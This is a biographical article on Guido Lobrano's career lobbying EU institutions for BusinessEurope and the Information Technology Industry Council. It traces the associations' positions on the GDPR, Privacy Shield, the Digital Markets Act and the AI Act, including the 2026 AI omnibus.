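# Guido Lobrano's career in Brussels trade associations

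## Legal training and the years at BusinessEurope

Guido Lobrano is an Italian-trained lawyer who represents the technology industry before EU institutions. The European Internet Forum, a discussion body led by members of the European Parliament, lists him as Senior Vice President and Director General for Europe at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington-based trade association. Trade associations use money from their members, which may be companies or other associations, to represent those members' shared interests to lawmakers. Before joining ITI in October 2017, Lobrano worked for BusinessEurope, the Brussels confederation of national business federations. His office at ITI has since dealt with laws including the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act.

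### How an EU law is made

The European Commission proposes most EU laws and enforces some of them. It usually holds a public consultation before publishing a proposal, and outsiders often find this the easiest time to change a law, because no official has yet had to defend a text in public. Associations send written replies and evidence gathered from their members. In January 2016, for example, BusinessEurope (2016) answered a consultation on online platforms, data, cloud computing and the "collaborative economy" (services such as home-sharing and ride-hailing). It opened its reply by claiming that a completed digital single market could bring Europe 4% of GDP by 2020.

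The proposal then goes to the co-legislators, which are the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers. Each decides on its own amendments. Negotiators from both then meet, with the Commission present, to agree on a single text in meetings called trilogues. At this stage, an association argues over articles and single words. It writes to members of Parliament before votes, briefs the national officials who prepare the Council's position, and asks for meetings with committee chairs. In one issue of its weekly newsletter, BusinessEurope (2017) reported a meeting with Vicky Ford, chair of the Parliament's internal market committee, about a draft law on accessibility for people with disabilities, and a letter to key members of Parliament before a vote on emissions trading.

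An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets goals that each state has to write into its own law, sometimes very late. The EU adopted a directive on collective consumer lawsuits in 2020, but Luxembourg's parliament did not pass the law implementing it until 30 October 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Luxembourg implements collective redress in consumer law* (2025). Lobbying continues after the EU adopts a law, both in national capitals and with the regulators who write guidance on how to read the new rules.

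### Education and first jobs

The fullest account of Lobrano's early career is *Guido Lobrano*, a profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts. The profile's wording appears to come from ITI. Lobrano took his law degree at the University of Sassari, in Sardinia, and holds a diploma from the University of Vienna through Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme. He then practised EU and international law at firms in Belgium, France, Italy and the United States.

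Neither The Org nor the European Internet Forum names these firms or gives dates for the jobs, so it is unclear how long he practised. His start date at BusinessEurope is also missing. The earliest dated file listed for his work there is a telecoms reform of 2008–2009, which suggests that he had moved from legal practice to lobbying by 2009.

### BusinessEurope and his post there

BusinessEurope's direct members are national federations such as Confindustria in Italy and the BDI in Germany. In *Legal issues of digitalisation in Europe* (2017), a survey report that Lobrano helped to edit, BusinessEurope described itself as speaking for companies of all sizes in 34 countries; the number is now 36. It is also a recognised "social partner", so the EU consults it as the employers' side on social and labour policy. To give an idea of its scale, LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE*, a data card drawn from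 the EU's register of lobbyists, puts its lobbying costs for 2023, six years after Lobrano left, at between €6 million and €6.5 million and its lobbying staff at 31 full-time equivalents.

BusinessEurope's lobbyists can only ask for what both buyers and sellers of digital services will accept. Carmakers, banks and retailers mostly buy these services, while software and telecoms companies sell them. The 2017 survey gives some sense of the mix. BusinessEurope and the law firm Noerr questioned 190 managers in 20 countries that spring, of whom 39% worked in manufacturing and 26% in technology, media and telecoms. Access to data across borders was very or extremely important to the business models of 58% of respondents, and one complained of "too many different national laws". The sample was not representative of European business, and the editors assumed that the companies that replied were more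 digitally advanced than average. Even among these companies, liability for artificial intelligence was not a high priority.

Lobrano was deputy director for legal affairs, internal market and digital economy. According to The Org, he was in charge of digital and technology policy and of legislation on antitrust and state aid (the EU's limits on government subsidies to companies), and he coordinated the single market policy team. The February 2017 newsletter lists him as the contact for BusinessEurope's recommendations on merger control. The Commission was considering whether to review takeovers based on the price paid as well as the companies' turnover, which would cover expensive purchases of young firms with few sales. BusinessEurope welcomed simpler procedures for harmless mergers but called the extra price threshold excessive.

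### The files

According to The Org, Lobrano "led" BusinessEurope's advocacy on the Commission's broad digital strategies and "covered" the debates on particular laws, including the GDPR. "Covered" suggests a more modest role in the work on those laws, which also involved colleagues, committee chairs and member federations.

The telecoms review of 2008–2009 revised the EU's rules for telephone and broadband networks. National governments and the European Parliament argued over how much say Brussels should have over national telecoms regulators and how far those regulators could force former state monopolies to open their networks to competitors. The reform passed at the end of 2009 and set up a joint body of the national regulators.

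Collective redress, the EU's term for lawsuits that many consumers bring together, took far longer. Business groups feared American-style class actions, in which lawyers and outside investors can profit from weak claims. In 2013 the Commission issued a non-binding recommendation with safeguards against this: the loser pays the costs, and consumers have to opt in to a case. The Commission proposed a binding law only in 2018, after Lobrano had left, so his work on the issue came before there was a draft law to amend. A critic quoted by EUbusiness complained that the proposal compromised both safeguards. According to EUbusiness' *Class actions in Europe move a step closer* (2020), the directive that followed requires every member state to allow representative actions, both to stop an infringement and to obtain redress.

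The Digital Agenda for Europe was a programme of planned laws and targets on matters such as broadband coverage and online trade. It succeeded the i2010 strategy, on which Lobrano also led the advocacy. The Org lists the Digital Agenda with the year 2012, but the Commission launched it in May 2010. The date most likely refers to the Commission's December 2012 review of the programme, which included a new list of priorities.

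The European Commission's *A Digital Single Market Strategy for Europe* (2015), published on 6 May, aimed to let people and companies buy, sell and use services online anywhere in the EU under the same conditions. It opened with a call to break down "national silos" in the rules. Lobrano made a statement on the subject under his own name on 13 January 2016, when he presented BusinessEurope's recommendations to a Council working party on industry that was preparing a meeting of ministers. He asked for regulation that would not date quickly, for digital skills, and for standards that let different systems work together. BusinessEurope (2016) added that governments should above all avoid fragmentation into 28 separate national approaches.

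That worry could lead BusinessEurope to ask for more EU law. In November 2016 it joined the technology association DIGITALEUROPE, the carmakers' association ACEA and two other groups in calling for legislation against national rules that force companies to store data inside one country (BusinessEurope, *Joint industry statement on the free flow of data*, 2016). The Commission proposed such a law in September 2017.

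The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was the largest of these files. The Commission proposed it in 2012 to replace a 1995 directive, which each country had written into national law in its own way. Lobrano (2014) set out the business view in *Strengthening Data Protection Standards in Europe*, a short set of slides from July 2014, while the Parliament and the Council were still working on the bill. He called the "one-stop shop" a major improvement. It would let a company active in several countries deal mainly with the data protection authority in the country of its main base. He also wanted the authorities to have clear and harmonised powers. But he was wary of limits on what companies could do with data. Trust was crucial, he argued, but restricting the collection, use and transfer of data was "not the solution".

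The last file, the move from Safe Harbor to Privacy Shield, concerned transfers of personal data from the EU to the United States. EU law allows such transfers only if the data keeps protection essentially equivalent to that in Europe. Safe Harbor, which dated from 2000, let American companies self-certify that they followed a set of privacy principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down on 6 October 2015, partly over concerns about surveillance by American authorities, in a case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. Negotiators announced its successor, Privacy Shield, on 2 February 2016, and the Commission adopted it on 12 July.

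BusinessEurope lobbied hard in those nine months, mostly through people other than Lobrano. Its director general, Markus Beyrer, signed the main letter to the regulators, and Liam Benham, vice-chair of its digital economy task force, put the case to them in person in January 2016. The newsletter item on that meeting lists Lobrano only as the contact.

### The meeting of 19 December 2016

By the end of 2016, the argument over the GDPR and Privacy Shield had moved to how they would work. The GDPR had become law that spring but would apply only from 25 May 2018, and Privacy Shield was five months old. On 19 December, Lobrano took part in a meeting about both with Commission vice-president Andrus Ansip, who was responsible for the digital single market, and Věra Jourová, the commissioner for justice and consumers. BusinessEurope's *Meeting Vice-President Ansip and Commissioner Jourová on General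 Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a one-paragraph news item, describes the meeting but does not include the commissioners' replies. The meeting was for "stakeholders", so Lobrano was presumably one of several lobbyists there.

On the GDPR, he asked the Commission to prioritise implementation and focus on consistency, partly through closer dialogue with the national data protection authorities. Although the regulation applies directly in every member state, it leaves some choices to national governments. Each can, for instance, set the age, between 13 and 16, at which a child can consent to an online service using their personal data, and each can add rules on employees' data. Six weeks later, Lobrano spoke in Rome at a conference of the Italian federation Confindustria, on a panel with the head of Italy's data protection authority. According to BusinessEurope, he argued that governments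 had wide scope to tailor the regulation and needed to "step up their efforts" to apply it consistently, and that the Commission should press them to justify any departures.

If ten countries each interpreted a regulation differently, a company with staff and customers in all of them would again face much of the cost that the regulation was meant to remove. This is as true for a manufacturer as for a search engine, so consistent interpretation was a natural demand for a confederation whose members disagreed about many other issues.

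Lobrano told the commissioners that Privacy Shield was becoming a critical part of transatlantic trade, and that the EU and the United States should keep cooperating to reassure people that both would honor their commitments. In a November 2015 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope (2015) explained why firms outside the technology industry cared. Without a legal basis for transfers, an American group might be unable to process its European subsidiaries' payroll or run a global supply chain. Companies that had never used Safe Harbor would still be affected if their suppliers relied on it.

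The two associations found fault with the other legal routes. Standard contract clauses fitted poorly where data passed through long chains of subcontractors. Binding corporate rules, a privacy code that regulators approve for transfers inside one group of companies, could take up to two years and about €1 million in legal fees and translations. The letter gives no source for these figures, and its signatories had reason to choose high ones. They were right, though, that a large multinational could pay for an alternative far more easily than a small exporter could.

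Lobrano's request for reassurance also concerned the weakest part of the arrangement. In its *Opinion 01/2016 on the EU* (2016), the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection regulators, found the draft of Privacy Shield an improvement on Safe Harbor but had concerns about its commercial side and about access to data for national security. The regulators repeated their position on 1 July, eleven days before the Commission adopted Privacy Shield. BusinessEurope took the opposite view. On the day of adoption, Beyrer declared in its *Privacy Shield will enhance legal certainty* (2016) that the arrangement gave citizens' data an adequate level of protection. Much depended on promises from the Obama administration, which in December 2016 had a month left in office. The news item does not mention the change of president, but any company that relied on those promises had reason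 to wonder about it.

Lobrano met the same two commissioners again on 24 May 2017, before the first annual review of Privacy Shield. He told them that a balanced and reliable framework for handling personal data in Europe and sending it to the United States was essential for any business, and BusinessEurope (2017) called on both sides to make the review a success. The Commission's report that October, the month Lobrano started at ITI, was positive. The regulators seem to have been less satisfied, since DIGITALEUROPE (2017) replied with regret that they had not recognised the efforts made on all sides. The regulators' doubts proved better founded than the business groups' confidence when the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield too in July 2020, again because of American surveillance law.

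BusinessEurope is still making the other request from December 2016. In an open letter of May 2026, its director general praised the GDPR as a mark of quality but complained that the EU's digital rules as a whole are often too complex to apply consistently. He added that rules which are hard to interpret are hard to enforce (BusinessEurope, 2026).

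## The opening and remit of ITI's Brussels office

In October 2017, Lobrano left BusinessEurope, a confederation of national federations, for ITI, an association of technology companies. ITI had lobbied the EU institutions for years without a permanent base in Europe, and it hired him to open one.

### ITI and its members

ITI has its head office on K Street in Washington. It dates from 1916, and its members include Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a ranking of technology associations. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* of Marco Leto Barone, a policy director in the Brussels office, puts the membership at 80 companies. In the EU's register of lobbyists, which LobbyFacts' *ITI* reproduces, ITI says it has members from Europe and Asia as well as North America, and staff in India, China, Brazil and South Korea.

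ITI mostly represents sellers of digital services, while BusinessEurope represents both sellers and buyers. A law that made it cheaper for customers to change cloud provider, for example, would probably set buyers against sellers within BusinessEurope. Within ITI, the disagreement would more likely be between the largest cloud companies and smaller ones hoping to win their customers.

A narrower membership does not always make agreement easier. When Washington's technology associations were considering a merger, Roll Call's *K Street Files* (2012) described Google and Microsoft as "outright enemies" that regularly attacked each other over competition issues. Other companies disagreed about how to spend their lobbying budgets. Any association with competing platforms among its members still faces this difficulty. For example, a rule that opens up one company's app store may help another company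 sell through it, while a chipmaker may not care.

ITI's largest members, such as Apple and Amazon, also have their own lobbyists. Both companies are among the ten biggest spenders on digital lobbying in Brussels, along with Meta and Microsoft, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*, which draws on an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying. An association lets them present a request as the industry's, which officials may find easier to accept than one from a single company with an obvious stake. A smaller member may get a hearing through ITI that it could not get alone.

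### The appointment in 2017

ITI hired Lobrano as senior director of global policy in Europe to launch a permanent office in Brussels. *DC tech trade association staffs up in Europe*, the Benton Institute's short summary of a news report, describes the hire. In the first year of Donald Trump's first presidency, Dean Garfield, then ITI's president, explained the hire by saying that the world was "becoming more global and integrated, in spite of what you hear" in American politics. The summary also attributes the hire to Europe's tightening control over technology companies.

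The two explanations are compatible, but the second fits the timing better. When Lobrano started, the GDPR was seven months from taking effect. On 21 September 2017, ITI met advisers to Pierre Moscovici, the tax commissioner, to discuss a paper on taxing the digital sector that the Commission had adopted that week. A tax on digital companies would have fallen heavily on some of ITI's best-known members.

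ITI came to Brussels later than some of its competitors. In November 2019 the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that its European branch had been working on technology policy there for a decade (CCIA, 2019). DIGITALEUROPE was also well established. But ITI had been active from a distance. It joined the EU register in January 2015, and LobbyFacts lists 17 high-level meetings it held with the Commission by September 2017. Six of these took place over three days in September 2016, with the staff of six commissioners, which looks like a delegation's visit from Washington.

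Lobrano already knew many of the people ITI wanted to reach. He had met Commissioner Věra Jourová about the GDPR and Privacy Shield in December 2016, and ITI discussed both subjects with her advisers in January and March 2017. He also knew the subjects well and had argued for much the same things as ITI on behalf of a wider group of companies.

His title has since changed at least twice. The biography on The Org describes him as vice president and director general for Europe ("director general" is a common Brussels title for the head of an association). The heading of the same page gives his title as senior vice president, so the biography text is apparently older. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* of Lobrano also gives the senior title. Neither page dates the promotions. An organisation chart on The Org's *ITI* page places his post among those directly below the president and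 chief executive, now Jason Oxman.

The changes seem to reflect seniority more than a new job, since Lobrano has led the Brussels office throughout. The register lists his European Parliament passes for ITI in 2019 and from 2022 until at least September 2025. The latest evidence that he holds the post is the European Internet Forum's profile of him, which was still online in August 2026.

### Staff and spending

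The Brussels office is on the Rue de la Loi, the same street as the Commission's headquarters. In its registration of 16 February 2024, ITI declared 12 people who lobbied the EU institutions. Four did so full time and eight for a quarter of their time, the equivalent of six full-time staff. The four are probably the core of the Brussels team, and some of the eight may work mainly in Washington. Oxman, for instance, held a Parliament pass at the time. In February 2025, five people held Parliament passes for ITI, including Lobrano and Leto Barone.

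Leto Barone joined the office as a policy fellow in March 2019, after internships at the Commission's digital department and at Brunswick, a communications consultancy, according to The Org's *Marco Leto Barone*. He is now policy director and leads ITI's European work on AI and data. Lobrano is responsible for this work as head of the office, but Leto Barone presumably handles much of the daily contact with officials on AI.

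ITI put its EU lobbying costs at between €600,000 and €699,999 for the financial year from December 2022 to November 2023, including between €25,000 and €49,999 for Acumen, a Brussels public affairs consultancy. BusinessEurope declared about ten times ITI's total for 2023. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time* (2025) reports a count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that puts the digital industry's EU lobbying spending at €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. ITI's share of the 2023 total was around 0.6%.

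The lobbyists declared these figures themselves, and organisations may count different things as lobbying costs, but the gap is far too wide for accounting differences to explain. ITI's office is small, and its member companies spend much more on lobbying in their own names.

A small office can extend its reach by signing letters with other associations. In April 2026, ITI and 14 other associations, including CCIA and the carmakers' association ACEA, signed EuroISPA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which called for a swift agreement on changes to the AI Act. The following month, ITI signed another joint statement, published by the Business Software Alliance, alongside groups as varied as MedTech Europe and the Taxpayers Association of Europe. Such a letter requires little from each signatory and shows officials that a demand has support beyond one sector,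 though it also makes it hard for an outsider to tell which association did the work.

### Meetings with the Commission

The Commission publishes records of lobbyists' meetings with commissioners, their cabinets (personal teams of advisers) and the heads of its departments. LobbyFacts lists 61 such meetings for ITI between June 2015 and January 2024, but some appear more than once. For example, one meeting with the trade commissioner, Phil Hogan, in Dublin in March 2020 has four entries. Without the apparent repeats, there are about 53 meetings, 17 from before the Brussels office opened and 36 from after.

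ITI averaged slightly under six meetings a year both before and after the office opened, counting from November 2014, when this record begins. So opening the office did not noticeably increase its access to the top of the Commission. The meetings still came in clusters. ITI had five between 18 and 21 March 2019, and on 28 January 2020, two months after a new Commission took office, it met the cabinets of President Ursula von der Leyen, Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton. Oxman or other executives may have flown in for these meetings. The list does not name ITI's attendees, so it does not show how many of the meetings Lobrano joined.

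A permanent office probably matters more for contact with people the list leaves out. Most officials who draft laws rank below department heads, and the Commission did not routinely publish their meetings with lobbyists. The list also omits members of Parliament and national diplomats. It has only one ITI meeting in 2023, in November, although the co-legislators were negotiating the AI Act that year. This is a poor measure of how hard ITI was lobbying, because by then the Parliament and the Council were making most of the decisions.

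ITI often met commissioners' cabinets before the Commission proposed a law. It discussed the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and other risks online, with Vestager's cabinet in January 2020, almost eleven months before the Commission proposed it. On 16 September 2022 it spoke to Breton's cabinet about product liability, the rules on who pays when a product causes harm. The Commission proposed new rules twelve days later. Other meetings came too late to affect a first draft. ITI discussed digital taxation with the cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis on 21 March 2018, the day the Commission proposed a digital tax.

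### The remit

Lobrano's two published biographies list different responsibilities. According to the one on The Org, he coordinates ITI's work on privacy, cybersecurity, AI and data, competition and platforms, and supports its work on digital trade and taxation. The newer one, from the European Internet Forum, omits privacy, cybersecurity, trade and tax, and adds connectivity, cloud and sustainability. The table compares both biographies with the subjects that ITI declared in the EU register in February 2024.

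| Subject | Older biography | Newer biography | EU register, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition and platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trade and taxation | Supporting role | No | Yes |
| Sustainability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud | No | Yes | No |
| Connectivity | No | Yes | No |

The changes may not mean much, because both biographies introduce their lists with "such as" and the writer may simply have left a subject out. Neither biography is dated, and speakers' profiles tend to feature whatever is topical. "Cloud" may also be little more than a new label for work that already came under data, since ITI met the head of the Commission's digital department about "Data & Cloud" in June 2022. Connectivity looks more like a real addition, and it would bring Lobrano back to telecoms, the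 subject of his earliest known file at BusinessEurope.

The meetings are firmer evidence of how ITI's priorities changed. Data transfers and the digital single market dominated in 2015 and 2016. Three meetings between September 2017 and March 2018 were about digital taxation. AI first appeared on the agenda in October 2018, and in February 2021 three meetings covered it together with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Both meetings in January 2024 were on digital subjects, one of them specifically on AI. Privacy and cybersecurity still came up. ITI discussed data transfers with the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, in April 2022, and cybersecurity was on the agenda as late as November 2023.

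This sequence largely follows the Commission's programme. A trade association has to respond to proposed laws, so a new subject on its list may reflect a decision by the Commission more than a change of mind among its members.

### The "Vision 2030" paper

ITI set out a more general programme in *Vision 2030: How to Enable Innovation and Ensure Competitiveness and Resilience Across Europe*, which has three parts: strategic priorities, a call to action and a scorecard for European policy. GovConExec's *Global Tech Advocacy Group Issues Game Plan for a Single European Market*, an undated summary based on ITI's press release, describes the paper's main requests. The summary treats the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, as still in preparation, so the paper must date from between September 2022, when the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act,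 and 2024.

ITI's overall request is for Europe to integrate further into a single market, which Lobrano had already called for at BusinessEurope. ITI also asks the EU to strengthen open trade and its relationships with partners elsewhere. Its American members have a more particular interest in this, because Europe is a large foreign market for them and they stand to lose if governments favour local suppliers. ITI had raised the issue before, at a January 2020 meeting with von der Leyen's cabinet that covered "technological sovereignty", the idea that Europe should depend less on technology from abroad. A European cloud company competing with Amazon might well welcome policies that ITI would call barriers to trade.

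ITI's most practical request is on technical standards. It wants Europe to change its approach in favour of what GovConExec calls a "global union on rules and standards". Under many EU product laws, a manufacturer that follows an approved European standard can presume its product meets the legal requirements. If that standard matches the international one, the company can sell the same design in Europe and elsewhere. If the two differ, the company may need a separate European version or a second round of testing. The EU, however, would have less freedom to write its own preferences into matching standards, for instance on safety or privacy.

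Finally, the paper suggests that lawmakers use technology to help meet Europe's sustainability goals. This may be why Lobrano's newer biography mentions sustainability, though it hardly comes up in ITI's high-level meetings. The closest reference is to "digital & green" policy, on the agenda for a February 2021 meeting with von der Leyen's cabinet.

When he launched the paper, Oxman said the EU could work with industry in this way on the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Few governments would object to innovation or competitiveness in general, but ITI's requests become more contentious when they concern the wording of a particular law.

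## ITI's positions on the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act

ITI made a similar complaint about the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the AI Act. In both, lawmakers used easily measured numbers to decide who should face the strictest rules, and ITI doubted that those numbers were closely related to the harm lawmakers wanted to prevent.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Commission proposed the DMA on 15 December 2020 because competition cases against large platforms were too slow. In such a case, the Commission has to define a market, then prove that a company dominates it and has abused that dominance. It investigated Google's shopping results for almost seven years before fining the company. The DMA instead sets duties in advance for a few very large platforms, called gatekeepers. For instance, gatekeepers may not rank their own products above competitors' products and must let users remove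 pre-installed apps.

A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market. It must also run a "core platform service", such as a search engine, app store or social network, that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. Its position must be entrenched or likely to become so. Under Article 3, the Commission can presume that a company meets these criteria if it reaches certain thresholds. Under the adopted law, a company is presumed to have a significant impact if it offers the same service in at least three member states and has either EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year. A service is presumed to be an important gateway if it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company's position is presumed to be entrenched if the service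 has met both user thresholds for three years. Companies that reach the thresholds have two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate them.

In its comments on the proposed Digital Markets Act, ITI asked lawmakers to replace some of the size criteria, or at least to add better evidence of a company's actual effect on the market, because it did not see how turnover and market value showed that effect. It also wanted to exclude services that businesses do not need to reach their customers. The objection to the size criteria was common in the industry. DIGITALEUROPE repeated it a year into the negotiations in *Final steps towards a targeted and predictable Digital Markets Act* (2022), and also complained that the criteria ignored market share.

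The objection has some force, because market value reflects what investors expect from a company worldwide, which may have little to do with Europe. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, made this argument against its designation, but the EU's General Court rejected it in July 2024. The judges accepted that a high global value, together with TikTok's many European users, was a sign of financial strength. Size alone also does not make a company a gatekeeper, because its service must reach the user thresholds too. Using market share would have brought back the long disputes over how to define a market that the Commission wanted to avoid.

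Lobrano was more conciliatory in the press release than ITI was in its list of requests. He said that ITI shared the aim of streamlining the rules and thought "improved accuracy and balance" would achieve it. He also called it "of utmost importance" that the DMA prevent a patchwork of national rules, and had said much the same about the GDPR while at BusinessEurope. Large platforms faced this risk, since Germany gave its competition authority special powers over them in January 2021, a month after the Commission's proposal.

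The co-legislators adopted the law in 2022 with little of what ITI wanted on designation. They kept turnover and market value as criteria and raised the thresholds from the proposed €6.5 billion and €65 billion. This helped some smaller platforms, but not ITI members as large as Apple, Google and Amazon. The law also still covers any "important gateway", a wider category than the necessary intermediaries ITI had in mind.

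ITI had also asked for a right to challenge the DMA's obligations. Article 3(5) lets a company that meets the thresholds argue, when it notifies the Commission, that it exceptionally does not meet the conditions behind them. The Commission can reject arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumptions into question, and can open a market investigation if the arguments do. The proposal already contained a version of this procedure, which the co-legislators narrowed by adding the word "exceptionally" and telling the Commission to disregard economic arguments about market definition. The proposal had already told it to disregard arguments about efficiency.

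Some challenges to designation have nevertheless succeeded. The Commission designated its first six gatekeepers in September 2023, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Apple, but accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not important gateways despite their size. In February 2024, after investigations, it also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing and Edge. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre critical of the DMA, still sees procedural problems in designation, including uneven standards of evidence.

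ITI wanted companies to be able to justify their practices by "identified public goals". The Digital Markets Act exempts gatekeepers from their duties only on grounds of public health and public security. The proposal had also listed public morality. The Act partly met ITI's request for duties tailored to each service. The Commission names the services that make a company a gatekeeper, and the duties apply to those services. Some duties cover only one type of service, such as the requirement to make messaging apps work with competitors' apps, but others apply to every service the Commission has named.

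Lobrano's own request was the most successful. Article 1 of the Digital Markets Act forbids member states to impose further obligations on gatekeepers for the sake of fair and open markets. But the Commission's proposal already included this ban, so ITI was defending existing text, and the law still allows national competition rules such as Germany's.

The Commission reviewed the DMA in April 2026 and declared it "fit for purpose". Brussels Signal's *Tech industry rejects EC’s ‘unbalanced’ evaluation on Digital Markets Act* quotes critical reactions from CCIA, the International Center for Law & Economics and the Chamber of Progress, but none from ITI. CCIA's complaint that enforcement was a "procedural black box" resembled ITI's earlier concern about procedural guarantees. Agence Europe's *Direct competitors of digital giants criticise European Commission’s poor implementation of DMA* summarises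 the opposite complaint from the gatekeepers' competitors, who described slow processes and delaying tactics by gatekeepers in their replies to the Commission's consultation.

### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its rules depend mainly on what an AI system is for. The law bans a few uses, such as social scoring. "High-risk" systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight, among others, before they go on sale. They include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and exams, and safety components of products such as medical devices. A third group faces only transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most other systems face almost no new duties. CCIA supported this risk-based approach on the day of the proposal. The proposal included fines of up to 6% of a company's global revenue, and the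 final law raised the maximum to 7%.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, did not fit this scheme well because they have no single use. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, halfway through the negotiations, the co-legislators began to discuss duties for the models themselves. The European Commission (2023) attributed the change to how quickly such models had become prominent.

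On 27 November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, ITI and five other associations signed a joint statement, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023). They argued that rules for a type of technology contradicted the principle of regulating uses according to their risk. They also objected to labelling models "highly capable" or "high impact" by criteria without a clear link to risk, and wanted any technical measure to rest on scientific consensus. They opposed new copyright requirements because EU law already let rightsholders opt out of having their works mined for data. However, they did ask for a formal way for model developers to pass information to the companies that use their models.

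The co-legislators reached a deal less than two weeks later. According to Bird & Bird's *Political agreement on the AI Act*, the deal required developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish summaries of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic" risks, also have to assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents. The final law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

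The associations lost on copyright and on separate rules for models. The AI Act's computing threshold resembles the DMA's thresholds, since computing is easy to measure but only loosely related to the harm a model might do. As under the DMA, a company that reaches the threshold can still argue for an exception, in this case by claiming that its model is exceptionally harmless. The associations did get a requirement that developers inform the companies that build on their models, but Parliament had put a similar requirement in its position five months before they asked for it.

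Lobrano's name is not on the joint statement. As head of the Brussels office, he was presumably involved in deciding whether to sign it. He commented publicly on the DMA but is not known to have done so on the AI Act.

### The AI omnibus

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives February 2025 as the start date for the bans on certain AI practices and August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models. Most of the other rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. Companies expected to rely on European technical standards to show them how to comply, but the standards were late.

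On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, which would delay the high-risk rules and simplify others. CCIA's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) called the wider package a welcome step that needed "bolder action". American technology lobbies wanted further changes to the computing threshold and the copyright rules, according to Digital Watch's *Tech groups welcome EU reforms as privacy advocates warn of retreat*. These were two of the points the associations had lost in 2023.

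ITI and 14 other associations set out their view of the omnibus in a joint EuroISPA statement on 10 April 2026. By then Parliament and the Council had each adopted a position and were negotiating. The statement called the proposal "an important step in the right direction" but asked for several changes. It names no individual, so it is not evidence of Lobrano's personal views.

Parliament voted for the agreed text on 16 June, after the Council promised in writing to approve it. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reproduces that text. The table compares it with the associations' requests.

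| Associations' position, April 2026 | Agreed text, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates for the high-risk rules | Accepted: December 2027 for uses such as hiring, August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Let sectoral laws govern AI in all the regulated products | Accepted for machinery only |
| 12 months' grace for marking AI-generated content | Four months |
| The same grace for systems launched after 2 August 2026 | Not accepted |
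| No public registration of systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk | Registration stays, with less information required |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Accepted |

The second request concerned products such as medical devices and lifts, which already have to meet EU safety rules and would also be covered by the AI Act. The associations supported a Parliament amendment that would have moved all such products to a different list, where AI requirements come through each product's own law. The co-legislators did this for machinery, and for the other products they let the Commission grant exemptions from particular AI Act requirements where the sectoral law already gives equivalent protection. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" so that AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as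 high-risk.

The associations did worst on marking AI-generated content. They wanted to extend the Commission's proposed grace period from six months to twelve, but the co-legislators cut it to four. The associations argued that a code of practice and official guidance on marking were still missing. A similar argument had worked for the high-risk rules, but marking is a narrower task than getting a medical device through a safety assessment, and lawmakers may have thought it more urgent as realistic fakes spread.

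### The dispute over lobbying

Critics saw the omnibus as the result of lobbying. In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the Commission's proposals on data protection and AI with the positions of technology companies and their associations. In *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry*, The Good Lobby (2026) counted seven of the eight changes as closely matching what the industry had wanted. The exception is probably a looser rule on automated decisions, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attributed mainly to insurers.

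Their sharpest criticism concerned registration. The AI Act lets a company decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a sensitive area, but the company must then enter the system in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop this duty, as DIGITALEUROPE and DOT Europe had requested. The two groups opposing the change argued that it would end public oversight of such decisions. This overstates the effect a little, because companies would still have had to record their reasons and show them to regulators on request. But regulators could hardly have asked about systems they didn't know existed. The co-legislators kept the database.

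The study quotes ITI only once, on sensitive personal data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health data, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. ITI asked the Commission to extend this permission to "the training of all AI systems" and general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl replied that statistical corrections for bias often fail and that the extension would give companies an excuse to collect more sensitive data. Their worry is reasonable, but a developer cannot easily check whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently without knowing applicants' ethnicity. Parliament and the Council broadly accepted the extension, but only where the data is strictly necessary and with the existing safeguards.

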